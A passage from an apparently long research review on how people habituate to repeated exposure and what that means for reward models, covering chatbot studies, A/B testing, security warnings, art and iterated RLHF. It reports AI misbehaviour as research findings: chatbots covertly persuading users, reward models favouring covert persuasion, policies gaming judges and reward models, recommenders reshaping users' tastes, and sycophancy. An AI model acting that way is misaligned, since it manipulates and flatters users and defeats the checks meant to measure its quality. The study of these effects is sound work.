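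In a different study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions for three turns each and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Reward models learn from this kind of first-exposure choice. The three-week participants were not offered the choice, so there is no matching figure for people who had already had 12 conversations with the sycophantic version.

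*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o daily by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice, and tracked their loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the use. The researchers asked what people thought of the chatbot only at the end. The trial can therefore compare wanting at the start and end of the month, but it cannot show whether liking changed.

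### Persuasion over repeated conversations

People might also become harder for a chatbot to persuade as they keep using it. The closest test covers a single sitting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a chat partner argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. The rate at which people followed Claude then fell by about 1 point with each further question, while the rate for the human persuaders did not fall. By the tenth question, Claude's lead was roughly 4 points.

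The figures resemble the warm chatbots' shrinking lead, but the decline seems to have a different cause. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not clearly fall when it argued for right ones. After people had confidently resisted a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable. A developer could prevent this kind of decline by making the chatbot truthful, but that would not stop people from getting bored with its manner.

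The evidence over longer periods comes from single messages or very infrequent ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 14% of the AI's immediate effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted people again months later. This shows that the effect of one conversation fades, but people might respond just as strongly to a second.

After four introductory weeks, Velez and colleagues instructed some participants' chatbots to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.03 standard deviations, and the weekly estimates showed no trend. At the end of the study, participants whose chatbot had been neutral had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. But 40% of the covert group never encountered the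 subject, and the average participant encountered it only two or three times, so participants had little chance to tire of repeated arguments.

Even so, the covert group became slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change. Velez and colleagues also replayed opening messages from these conversations and scored the replies with an open reward model, which rated covert replies 0.41 standard deviations above openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on that reward would discourage open persuasion before any user had tired of it.

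Data already collected may provide better evidence on repeated persuasion. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a public dataset of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI in four waves, with persuasion measured after each session. Kirk and colleagues also ran weekly persuasion tasks about moral dilemmas and charitable donations, and plan to report the results separately.

### What payment conceals

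All the month-long trials paid people to return, so researchers could follow reactions that a product's developer would miss. Payment also makes the amount of use a poor measure of appeal. Fang and colleagues asked for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 (4.4 in the text group). Average use changed little over the four weeks, which reflects the instructions more than the chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid for at least ten conversations a week during the eight weeks of covert persuasion, which may be why participants who said they were less inclined to continue still sent about as many messages.

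Many people stop using chatbots when they aren't paid to continue. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 108 no longer used any chatbots. The researchers couldn't know how many of the other 743 had also stopped.

None of these trials reports training a reward model on late-session ratings, or retraining its chatbot on what participants said. A developer who tried this with a real product would have to account for users who had left. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would rate it 80 and the other half, who have become bored, would rate it 40, for an average of 60. If half of the bored users leave, the average rises to about 67, although nobody likes the chatbot any better. A reward model updated on the remaining users' ratings would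 then score the chatbot's style higher, even though that style drove the others away.

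## Habituation measured with advertisements, security warnings and paintings

To measure how exposure changes people's reactions, researchers need to show the same thing at the same time to people who have already seen different amounts of it. Chatbot studies rarely do this, but web companies have done it for years because they need to know whether a change that works this week will still work in three months.

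Website operators test most changes with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some visitors to the old version (A) and others to the new one (B) and compares what they do. Running the test for longer doesn't reveal how people adapt. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why, using advertisements on Google's search pages. The immediate effect of B is often much larger than any gradual change in people's behaviour, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the site. If B's lead shrinks from 5% to 4% over three months, visitors may have grown used to B, or the change may be seasonal. The Google team tried to correct for such shifts with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

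They changed the experiment instead. After the A/B test, both groups get the same version for a while, which the team calls a post-period. Any difference that remains must come from what people saw earlier. Suppose one group has spent three months with many advertisements on each page and another with few, and Google then shows both groups identical pages. If the first group clicks on 1.9% of the advertisements and the second on 2.0%, heavy advertising has made people 5% less willing to click. (These figures are invented.)

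A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team added a way to track the change during the treatment. Each day they showed B, for that day only, to a new random set of browsers from a large pool that otherwise got A. The people using these browsers were almost new to B, while the long-term group had seen it for weeks. Comparing the two groups on the same day showed how much the long-term group had changed so far. In reward-model terms, the newcomers' reaction is what a frozen model would have recorded, and the difference between the groups is the stale-reward mismatch.

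### What people learned about advertisements

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), a paper from Google, found that users became less likely to click on advertisements after being shown poor ones ("ads blindness") and more likely to click after being shown good ones ("ads sightedness"). The paper measures quality by how relevant an advertisement is and how good a page it leads to. Habituation to repetition alone would not depend on quality. People seem to have been learning whether Google's advertisements were worth their attention, and they applied what they learned to new advertisements on new searches. The method compares two groups of users, so it can't detect boredom that affects both equally, and some ordinary habituation may have gone unmeasured.

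Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, Hohnhold and colleagues found that each group's willingness to click approached a new settled level. The paths roughly followed exponential curves with a shared learning rate λ:

change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−λt))

If half of the remaining change happened each month, a three-month study would capture seven eighths of the total. A company that knows the rate can estimate people's settled reaction before they reach it.

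The team also built models that use immediately available measures of quality to predict the long-term change, and used these models to set goals for the advertising system. This resembles training a reward model to predict the settled reaction instead of the first one. But they had very few data points, because each one was a whole study, usually with about three months of treatment. The models worked for changes in which advertisements people saw, but changes to the design of the page were much harder to understand.

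On phones, the long-term effects were strong enough for Google to cut the number of search advertisements by about 50% over two years. In one step of this cut, which Gwern quotes from the paper in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Google introduced pages with fewer advertisements to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Clicks per advertisement rose immediately in each group, because the remaining advertisements were better, and then kept rising. Groups that had switched earlier clicked more than those that had just switched, which indicates that users were learning. The total rise, including the immediate part, was at most about 20%.

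Google estimated that the cut would increase revenue in the long run. With the same number of searches, halving the advertisements and raising clicks per advertisement by 20% would reduce total clicks by 40%, so Gwern infers that people must have searched much more. That inference is shaky, because the 20% comes from one of several launches and the price of a click may also have changed. The Google team found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine.

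People did leave other services. Gwern describes a trial in which the music service Pandora randomly assigned 34 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The effect built up over time, and by the end, people who heard 5.0 advertisements an hour listened 2.8% less than those who heard the usual 3.6, while people who heard 2.7 listened 1.7% more. About 41% of the lost listening came from people who were no longer active in the final month, so a survey of current listeners would have missed them.

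The loss in use from ads doesn't always build up gradually. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) tested different ad densities on LinkedIn. According to Gwern, most of the loss in use appeared immediately, though the trial lasted only three months.

### Finding a novelty effect in an ordinary test

Google's design requires extra groups of users and changes to the testing system. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a cheaper method that Microsoft uses on ordinary A/B tests. If T is the average result in the group with the new version and C the average in the group with the old one, the estimated learning by period t is

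(T at t − T at 1) − (C at t − C at 1)

This difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. It assumes that, without learning, the new version's advantage would be the same in every period.

An invented example shows how the Microsoft and Google methods can give different results. A site tests a new design in a quiet week and again seven weeks later, when holiday traffic raises all clicking by 30%.

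| Group | Clicks per user, week 1 | Clicks per user, week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old design throughout | 10 | 13 |
| New design throughout | 12 | 13.5 |
| New design from week 8 only | 10 | 15.6 |

Microsoft's method needs only the top two rows. It gives (13.5 − 12) − (13 − 10) = −1.5, which suggests that interest fell by 1.5 clicks. Google's method compares regular users with newcomers in week 8 and gives 13.5 − 15.6 = −2.1. The results differ because the holiday raised the design's first-sight advantage from 2 to 2.6, which Microsoft's difference-in-differences doesn't account for. Both methods give the design a remaining lead of 0.5, which is enough to decide whether to keep it, but measuring how much people have changed requires the newcomers' data.

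Sadeghi and colleagues consider seasonal distortions of this size rare, and their method needs fewer users. Under their assumptions, the variance is 2kσ²/n for Google's estimate and 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n for Microsoft's, where n is the number of users, k the number of groups in Google's design, σ² the variance between users, and ρ the correlation between one user's results in two periods. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, Google's design would need seven times as many users as Microsoft's for the same precision.

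In one example from Sadeghi and colleagues, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on the Microsoft News homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. The increase on the button itself then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people who wanted Outlook.com kept pressing the button, hoping it would work as before. Microsoft stopped the test early, but a system trained to increase first-week clicks would have learned to make confusing changes like this one.

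Another example from Sadeghi and colleagues is less convincing. An application showed some users a special page about its latest update, but only the first time they opened the updated application. After that, both groups saw the same thing. Over the first three days, users in the special-page group viewed the regular page 5.1% less than the other group. By the third week the gap was 1.2% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the change to learning, but the gap would have shrunk even without learning because the special page appeared only once.

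LinkedIn runs so many tests that it looks for novelty effects automatically. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, fit a curve to the first week of daily effects, where t is the day of the test:

effect on day t = b₀ + b₁/t^0.35 + b₂/t²

Over a week, the middle term shrinks by about half and the last term by 98%, so together they can describe a slow decline, a sudden one or a mixture. The system flags a test if the curve fits well (an R² of at least 0.8) and moves in only one direction, and if the largest daily effect differs from the smallest at a strict significance level. If a test starts on a Saturday, the system can still flag a weekend effect as novelty. Novelty effects were most common after big redesigns, in notifications, and in recommendations drawn from a small pool of candidates.

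Daily effects can't show how large the novelty effect is, because each day's users include both newcomers and regulars. Suppose a notification increases visits by 10% among people who have never had one and by 2% among people used to them. If half the users on the seventh day are newcomers, that day's effect is 6%, and the decline looks half as large as it is. To measure the novelty effect, Chen, Liu and Xu recommend giving the feature to one group until its reaction settles, then giving it to another and comparing the two. Google's method uses the same principle.

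### Warnings that change their appearance

An obvious remedy for habituation is to vary what people see. Researchers have tested this with computer security warnings, which people quickly learn to dismiss. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning. "Polymorphic" warnings, which keep changing their appearance, held people's attention better, but this result covers only a single session.

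In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation over days and then weeks. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day. Half of each person's warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, shaking, or growing in size.

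Attention fell both within each day and over the week. The average number of fixations, the points where the eyes came to rest, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by 0.31 for a fixed warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Across the week, the reductions were 0.115 and 0.091 per showing, so varying the warning helped proportionally less over the longer period. Attention partly recovered overnight, but no more for changing warnings than for fixed ones.

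The second experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, students used their own phones to download and rank three apps a day from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that would be allowed to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and used a quiz to confirm that they knew the rule. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included in the analysis. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of which were risky.

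| Appearance of warnings | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Variation slowed the decline, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have prevented the same outcome eventually. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each warning lowered the log-odds of rejecting a risky app by 0.027 if the warnings' appearance was fixed and by 0.012 if it changed. If that slower decline had continued, the rejection rate of students with changing warnings would have fallen to 55% after about six weeks, though it might have levelled off before then. The researchers had made 16 versions of the warning and introduced four new ones every four days, enough for 16 days. The experiment ended after 15 days, so it didn't test how students would react once every version was familiar.

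The students may also have stopped obeying the warnings because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with changing warnings remained much more careful. This difference shows that appearance mattered, but the 11-point fall in that group could still come from learning that ignoring the warnings did no harm.

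The students apparently still thought the risks were serious. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. A reward model trained on their late choices would predict that many of them didn't mind an app selling their browsing data. Their early reactions were a better guide to what they wanted, because repetition had since weakened their attention.

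### Paintings that people see again and again

Repeated exposure can also give people time to form a better judgment, and some of the evidence comes from art. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that famous paintings owe part of their popularity to the mere exposure effect. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, he showed undergraduates impressionist paintings for two seconds at a time during a lecture course. In his 2003 paper, adults tended to prefer images they were likely to have seen more often, whether or not they recognised them. Children showed no such preference. The classroom showings matter more than the correlation with fame because Cutting chose what the students saw, whereas good paintings may be reproduced more often because they are good.

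In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues tested whether repeated exposure would also increase people's liking for paintings that critics consider bad. They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that people liked Millais's paintings more after repeated exposure and Kinkade's less.

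If liking depended only on familiarity or only on boredom, it should have changed in the same direction for both painters. The opposite results suggest that something in the paintings matters too, and Meskin and colleagues think it is quality. A glance may be enough to enjoy a glowing cottage window but not to notice that the whole picture is crude. On this account, people who have seen a Kinkade several times have a lower but better-informed opinion of it than people who have seen it once. Google's finding that people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones also suggests that quality affects how people respond to repeated exposure.

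But the experiment is a weak basis for a general rule. The paper's summary, quoted by Improbable Research (2013), is that "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less", but Kinkade was the only bad artist it tested. His paintings differ from Millais's in many ways besides quality. Bright colours and sentimental scenes might become tiresome faster than muted ones, even if viewers never noticed a flaw. The experiment would need at least one more bad painter, with a different style, to separate these explanations.

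The way the team chose its paintings adds to the doubt. Meskin and colleagues explain on their publisher's blog that they considered another painter whose work seemed bad, but dropped the paintings because they "grew on us". By their criteria, they should have come to like bad paintings less. The argument is partly circular, because they excluded paintings that might have contradicted it. The gain for Millais agrees with Cutting's results, but the loss for Kinkade needs replication with paintings that independent judges choose in advance.

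A break could help to distinguish a better-informed reaction from a tired one. Tiredness should fade with rest, just as attention to the security warnings partly recovered overnight, but someone who has learned to see a flaw should still see it a month later. If viewers liked Kinkade's paintings again after a few weeks without them, boredom would better explain why they had come to like them less.

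### Varied content in a repeated manner

A chatbot's content changes with every question, but its tone, layout and common phrases recur. Similarly, the students with fixed warnings saw permissions that differed from app to app in a warning that always looked the same, and they rejected far fewer risky apps after three weeks. Google's users also became less willing to click on advertisements they had never seen. Varied content is therefore unlikely to stop people from habituating to a chatbot's style.

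Developers could also vary the manner, but the warning experiments support this only as a way to hold attention. Nobody asked the students whether they enjoyed warnings that shook or changed colour, and a chatbot user might find a constantly changing personality more irritating than a familiar one. Variation also needs a steady supply of new forms. A chatbot with ten ways of opening an answer may keep its appeal longer than one with a single opening, but a daily user will soon have seen all ten.

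People adapted to warnings within days and to search advertisements over months, but these speeds don't transfer to chatbots. Warnings and advertisements are interruptions that most people would rather not see, whereas people choose to talk to a chatbot. The painting studies are even further from chatbot use, because they repeated exactly the same image and a chatbot seldom repeats a whole answer. However, their results give developers a reason not to assume that every fall in approval is boredom. For example, users who turn against a flattering style after a month may have realised that the praise had little to do with their work.

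Google's method is the easiest to apply to chatbots. Two groups would use different versions of a chatbot for several weeks, then both would use the same version for a week, and researchers would compare their ratings. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues did not include such a final week.

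## Training experiments that refresh the reward model

Developers already retrain reward models on fresh judgments, usually because the policy has changed rather than because people have changed. Training moves the policy away from the answers that the reward model learned from. The KL penalty limits this movement, but *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that it doesn't fix a reward that the policy can exploit.

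*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports an example of exploitation in which small language models were trained to solve problems, with a judge model's verdict on each answer as the reward. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 test problems rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy. Under a weaker judge, one small model's accuracy fell from about 33% to 2%.

Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week in 2022, and Meta trained Llama 2 in several rounds with fresh data in 2023. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that Anthropic wanted to fix reward models that had become unreliable for high-scoring answers, which were too rare in the training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such updating as now normal in production.

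### Four rounds with a fixed judge

To learn whether refreshing fixes overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good each answer is. They usually replace people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the answers' true quality. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters from AlpacaFarm, a public simulation of human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they refreshed had 70 or 160 million.

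In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

In the first round, the policy's true score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original model. (Nats are the units of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Answers had at most 256 tokens, or word pieces, so on average the policy gave each token in its answers at least 2.2 times the probability the original model would have. The KL penalty had little effect because, with β = 0.0001, a distance of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward. By the fourth round,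 the true score stayed positive even at these distances.

How much refreshing helped depended on what the researchers carried over between rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round this method used 4,000 comparisons and the alternatives used only 1,000. With equal amounts of data, a sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest round alone.

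Combining the reward models themselves helped less. Averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the full-data version by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point in each round strongly affected the results. Restarting from the original model was the safest choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had lost much of the variety that further training needs. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

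Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The refreshed reward model and the gold model gave increasingly similar average scores, but the spreads of their scores still diverged when the policy moved far from the original. Even matching spreads wouldn't prove that the two models scored individual answers alike, because they could give high scores equally often but to different answers.

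Wolf and colleagues point out that their loop is performative prediction, since each reward model shapes the policy that generates the next round's data. A performatively stable reward model would have no errors for the policy to exploit. But the proof that repeated retraining converges doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy.

Keeping old comparisons is harmless in this experiment because the gold model would still label them the same way, but real users might not. If the share of people who prefer a playful answer to a plain one fell from 73% to 58%, 42% and 27% over four rounds, a reward model trained equally on all four would score the two styles the same, even though most people now preferred the plain one.

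### How retraining can reinforce errors

Gauthier and colleagues also use a judge that never changes, but they reach a more pessimistic conclusion about refreshing the reward model. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its answers become the training data for the reward model, which is the follower.

Let θ be the policy's settings and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's answers. A policy that took the retraining into account would maximise

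F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

By the chain rule, the slope of F has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first part is how the score changes if the reward model stays the same. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, is how the score changes because different answers lead to a different reward model. Standard training uses only the first part, even when the reward model will be retrained in a few steps.

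Without the second part, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. An answer's score is its true value plus the reward model's error. Training rewards both equally, so it moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Fresh labels correct those scores only after the policy has moved, and the next round moves it to other overrated answers. If the reward model is too simple to represent people's judgments, correcting its scores for some answers can also create errors in its scores for others.

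The simplest simulation shows this with answers that are lists of 50 numbers. The best answer has 2 in each of the first three places and 0 in the rest. The reward model is a weighted sum, which can't represent a peak, so increasing any number with a positive weight raises the score. Over 300 rounds, with the reward model retrained each time on only the latest answer, the policy put larger and larger values in the 47 irrelevant places, and the true value fell.

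The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, restores an approximation of the missing term. In its simplest form, it corrects each answer's score as follows:

corrected score = r(y) − c · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

U(y) is the answer's true value, c is the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. Suppose c · ‖∇r(y)‖² is 0.5 for two answers. The first has a score of 7 but a true value of 4, and the second has a score and a true value of 6. The correction lowers the first answer's score to 5.5 and leaves the second's at 6, so the policy learns to produce the second answer.

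In practice nobody knows U(y), so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high and the new one may be too, so this version lowers the new score further.

They tested both versions on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the method chose the one with the highest score, corrected or not. The policy then trained on that answer, while the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

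| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true values, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using the last two reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because it may come from extra information. Computing the first correction involved querying the simulated judge about all eight candidates, whereas standard training queried it only about the answer already chosen. The second correction avoids this problem, but its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each result also comes from a single training run.

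The judge was also an unusual stand-in for a person. It was another copy of Llama 3.2, and it rated each answer by how predictable the text was to that model. The experiments compare trained policies only with each other, so they don't show whether standard training made the policy worse than it was at the start. The evidence for collapse comes mainly from the small simulations.

### Why refreshing worked in one set-up and failed in the other

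The two papers differ in several ways that could explain their opposite conclusions.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 500 |
| New comparisons per round | 1,000 | 1 |
| What training changes in the reward model | The whole model | Only the final layer |
| Old comparisons | Reused every round | Not reused |
| Starting point of each round's policy | The original model | The previous policy |

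Gauthier and colleagues tested two of these differences in a simulation where each answer consisted of ten numbers and the reward model was a small neural network. Standard retraining on the 50 most recent answers led the policy away from the best answer. Widening the network's two layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the problem. Keeping every past answer for retraining, 20,000 by the end, also brought the policy close to the best answer, but keeping only the last 500 didn't reliably help.

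Wolf and colleagues' least successful version fits this pattern. It continued from the previous policy each round and trained the reward model on a fixed-size sample of comparisons, and its policy didn't recover. So the two papers may not disagree much. Refreshing seems to work when the reward model is large enough to learn the judge's preferences, its old data is kept, and the policy restarts from a safe starting point. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that in a related test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, later rounds slowed the growth of an unwanted bias but also slowed the gains in quality.

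Refreshing can cause swings even if nobody's taste changes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons of its own outputs. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy mostly produces A, the comparisons favour C. Once it mostly produces C, they favour B, and once it mostly produces B, they favour A again. The paper proves that the policy can oscillate indefinitely when updates are aggressive and most of the data comes from the policy itself. When preferences have a consistent order, the same settings can instead drive it to a single answer. Swings in a chatbot's style from one release to the next therefore don't prove that its users are getting bored.

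The main limitation of both RLHF studies is that the true value of an answer stays fixed across rounds. They test whether new labels can correct for changes in the policy, but not for changes in the audience. A remedy for the first problem can make the second worse, as the two-style example shows. There, retraining with a step size of 0.3 took the share of playful answers from 1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.55, on its way to 0.6. Suppose developers also add half of the latest change in the playful style's lead, in the spirit of the correction that uses two successive reward models. The share then goes from 1 to 0.4, 1, 0 and 1, and keeps alternating. The playful style's score fell because people had seen too much of it, and it would have recovered by itself. The correction responds to the fall as if it had revealed an error, and pushes the policy further away. With this correction, retraining is stable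 only for step sizes below 0.2, compared with 0.4 without it.

### Users who adapt to a recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates an audience that responds to the recommender. The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items closer to their taste. At every step the recommender offers a selection, the user picks an item, and then the user's taste shifts.

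The rule for these shifts comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose preferences that are easy to satisfy. Users who expect a certain kind of content grow to like it. Like the users in the model by Wei and colleagues, they move towards what they see instead of tiring of it. Carroll and colleagues also made users with tastes near one point on the circle choose more predictably. These users were easier to engage, so the recommender could gain from shifting people's tastes towards that point.

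A company sees only what it offered and what people chose, so the researchers had to estimate tastes from those records. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network uses a user's history to estimate their taste at the next step, and an assumed formula turns that taste into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices.

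The researchers could then simulate a recommender that nobody had deployed. They fed its selections to the network, sampled a choice from the network's prediction, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. The network predicted users' next tastes almost as well as a method that knew the true rules.

They separately scored how engaging each recommender's chosen items were for users' current tastes, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The starting tastes serve as a frozen reward model. The third score accounts for changes in taste that the recommender didn't direct.

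| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender produced the most engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one region, with items that would have had no value to them at the start. The recommender that optimized only for the next choice caused a milder version of the same shift, so a system can change its audience without planning to. An evaluation that used only fresh data would rank the long-run recommender as the best of the four.

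The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of all three scores. With long-run planning, this kept users close to their starting tastes, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised version. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

They also trained long-run recommenders entirely on user choices simulated by the network, then tested them on the "true" simulated users. The three scores totaled 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network had estimated 7.17 and 15.15, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated about twice the actual total for the harmful one, which was trained without the penalty. This may be because that recommender moved users into situations that were rare in the records. Reward models have the same weakness with unfamiliar answers.

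Planning ahead has different effects in these experiments because the judges differ. When true values are fixed, planning for the next retraining discourages a policy from giving overrated answers, because later labels will show that they are overrated. When people adapt, planning ahead also rewards a system for changing them. Planning ahead can be useful if people adapt by getting bored. In the two-style example, a policy that accounted for boredom would settle on the best mixture, with 40% playful answers.

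A penalty that suits users who grow to like what they see can also fail with users who tire of it. For the bored users of the all-playful chatbot, playful answers have an appeal of 4 and plain ones 6. The corresponding scores are 8 and 6 under their starting tastes, and would be 6 and 5.5 under a random half-and-half mixture. The three scores add up to 18 for playful answers and 17.5 for plain ones, so a policy that maximised this sum one answer at a time would keep giving playful answers to users who now prefer plain ones.

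### Experiments in which the judge changes

Some recent experiments do change the simulated judge's preferences, but on a schedule that the policy doesn't affect. In one test of *PEARL* (2026), a method for forgetting outdated preferences, the tastes of 75% of users reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed for seven. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a chatbot on how users respond to its answers, without separate ratings. When the experimenters reversed a simulated user's preferences, the chatbot quickly unlearned the old behaviour. Like the experiments on non-stationary DPO, these show that a system can follow a change in taste that it didn't cause.

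*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full loop. Language models played up to 20,000 shoppers, who picked one product in each of 15 rounds and periodically revised their own profiles based on their choices. The researchers retrained the recommender on the new choices after every round. They measured whether each shopper saw a narrower range of products and whether different shoppers saw increasingly similar ones. Recommenders that generate codes for products generally narrowed the range less than conventional ones.

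However, the shoppers had to choose something from every list, so a shopper who had tired of everything on offer would still have made a choice that looked normal. Each revised profile also kept the shopper's original interests, which limited how far tastes could move. The study did not measure boredom or satisfaction.

The simulated users in *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) may be a more suitable judge. They have changing internal states, such as fatigue and mood, and the researchers calibrated them against records of real behaviour. They matched those records more closely than simulated users who only followed a prompt. But the researchers designed them to evaluate recommenders, and matching what people click doesn't establish that the simulated fatigue grows or fades as real fatigue does.

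No published experiment appears to refresh a chatbot's reward model using a judge that habituates to the chatbot's own answers. Wolf and colleagues' set-up could do this with a small change, which would make the gold model's score for an answer fall as the share of recent answers in the same style rises, and recover when that share drops. Researchers could then compare a frozen reward model with one trained on only the latest round and one trained on all rounds.

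A control group of judges who saw the original policy's answers throughout would show how much of any change the trained policy had caused. The experiment could show which refresh schedules are stable at each assumed speed of habituation, but someone would still have to measure the actual speed in real users.

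## Reports from deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

Several companies have trained products on their users' reactions and published some of the results. Their reports cover far more people than any experiment, but each company chose what to measure and what to disclose. None of the reports below tracks how the same users react to one style over several months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

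On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI changed the chatbot's system prompt late on 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

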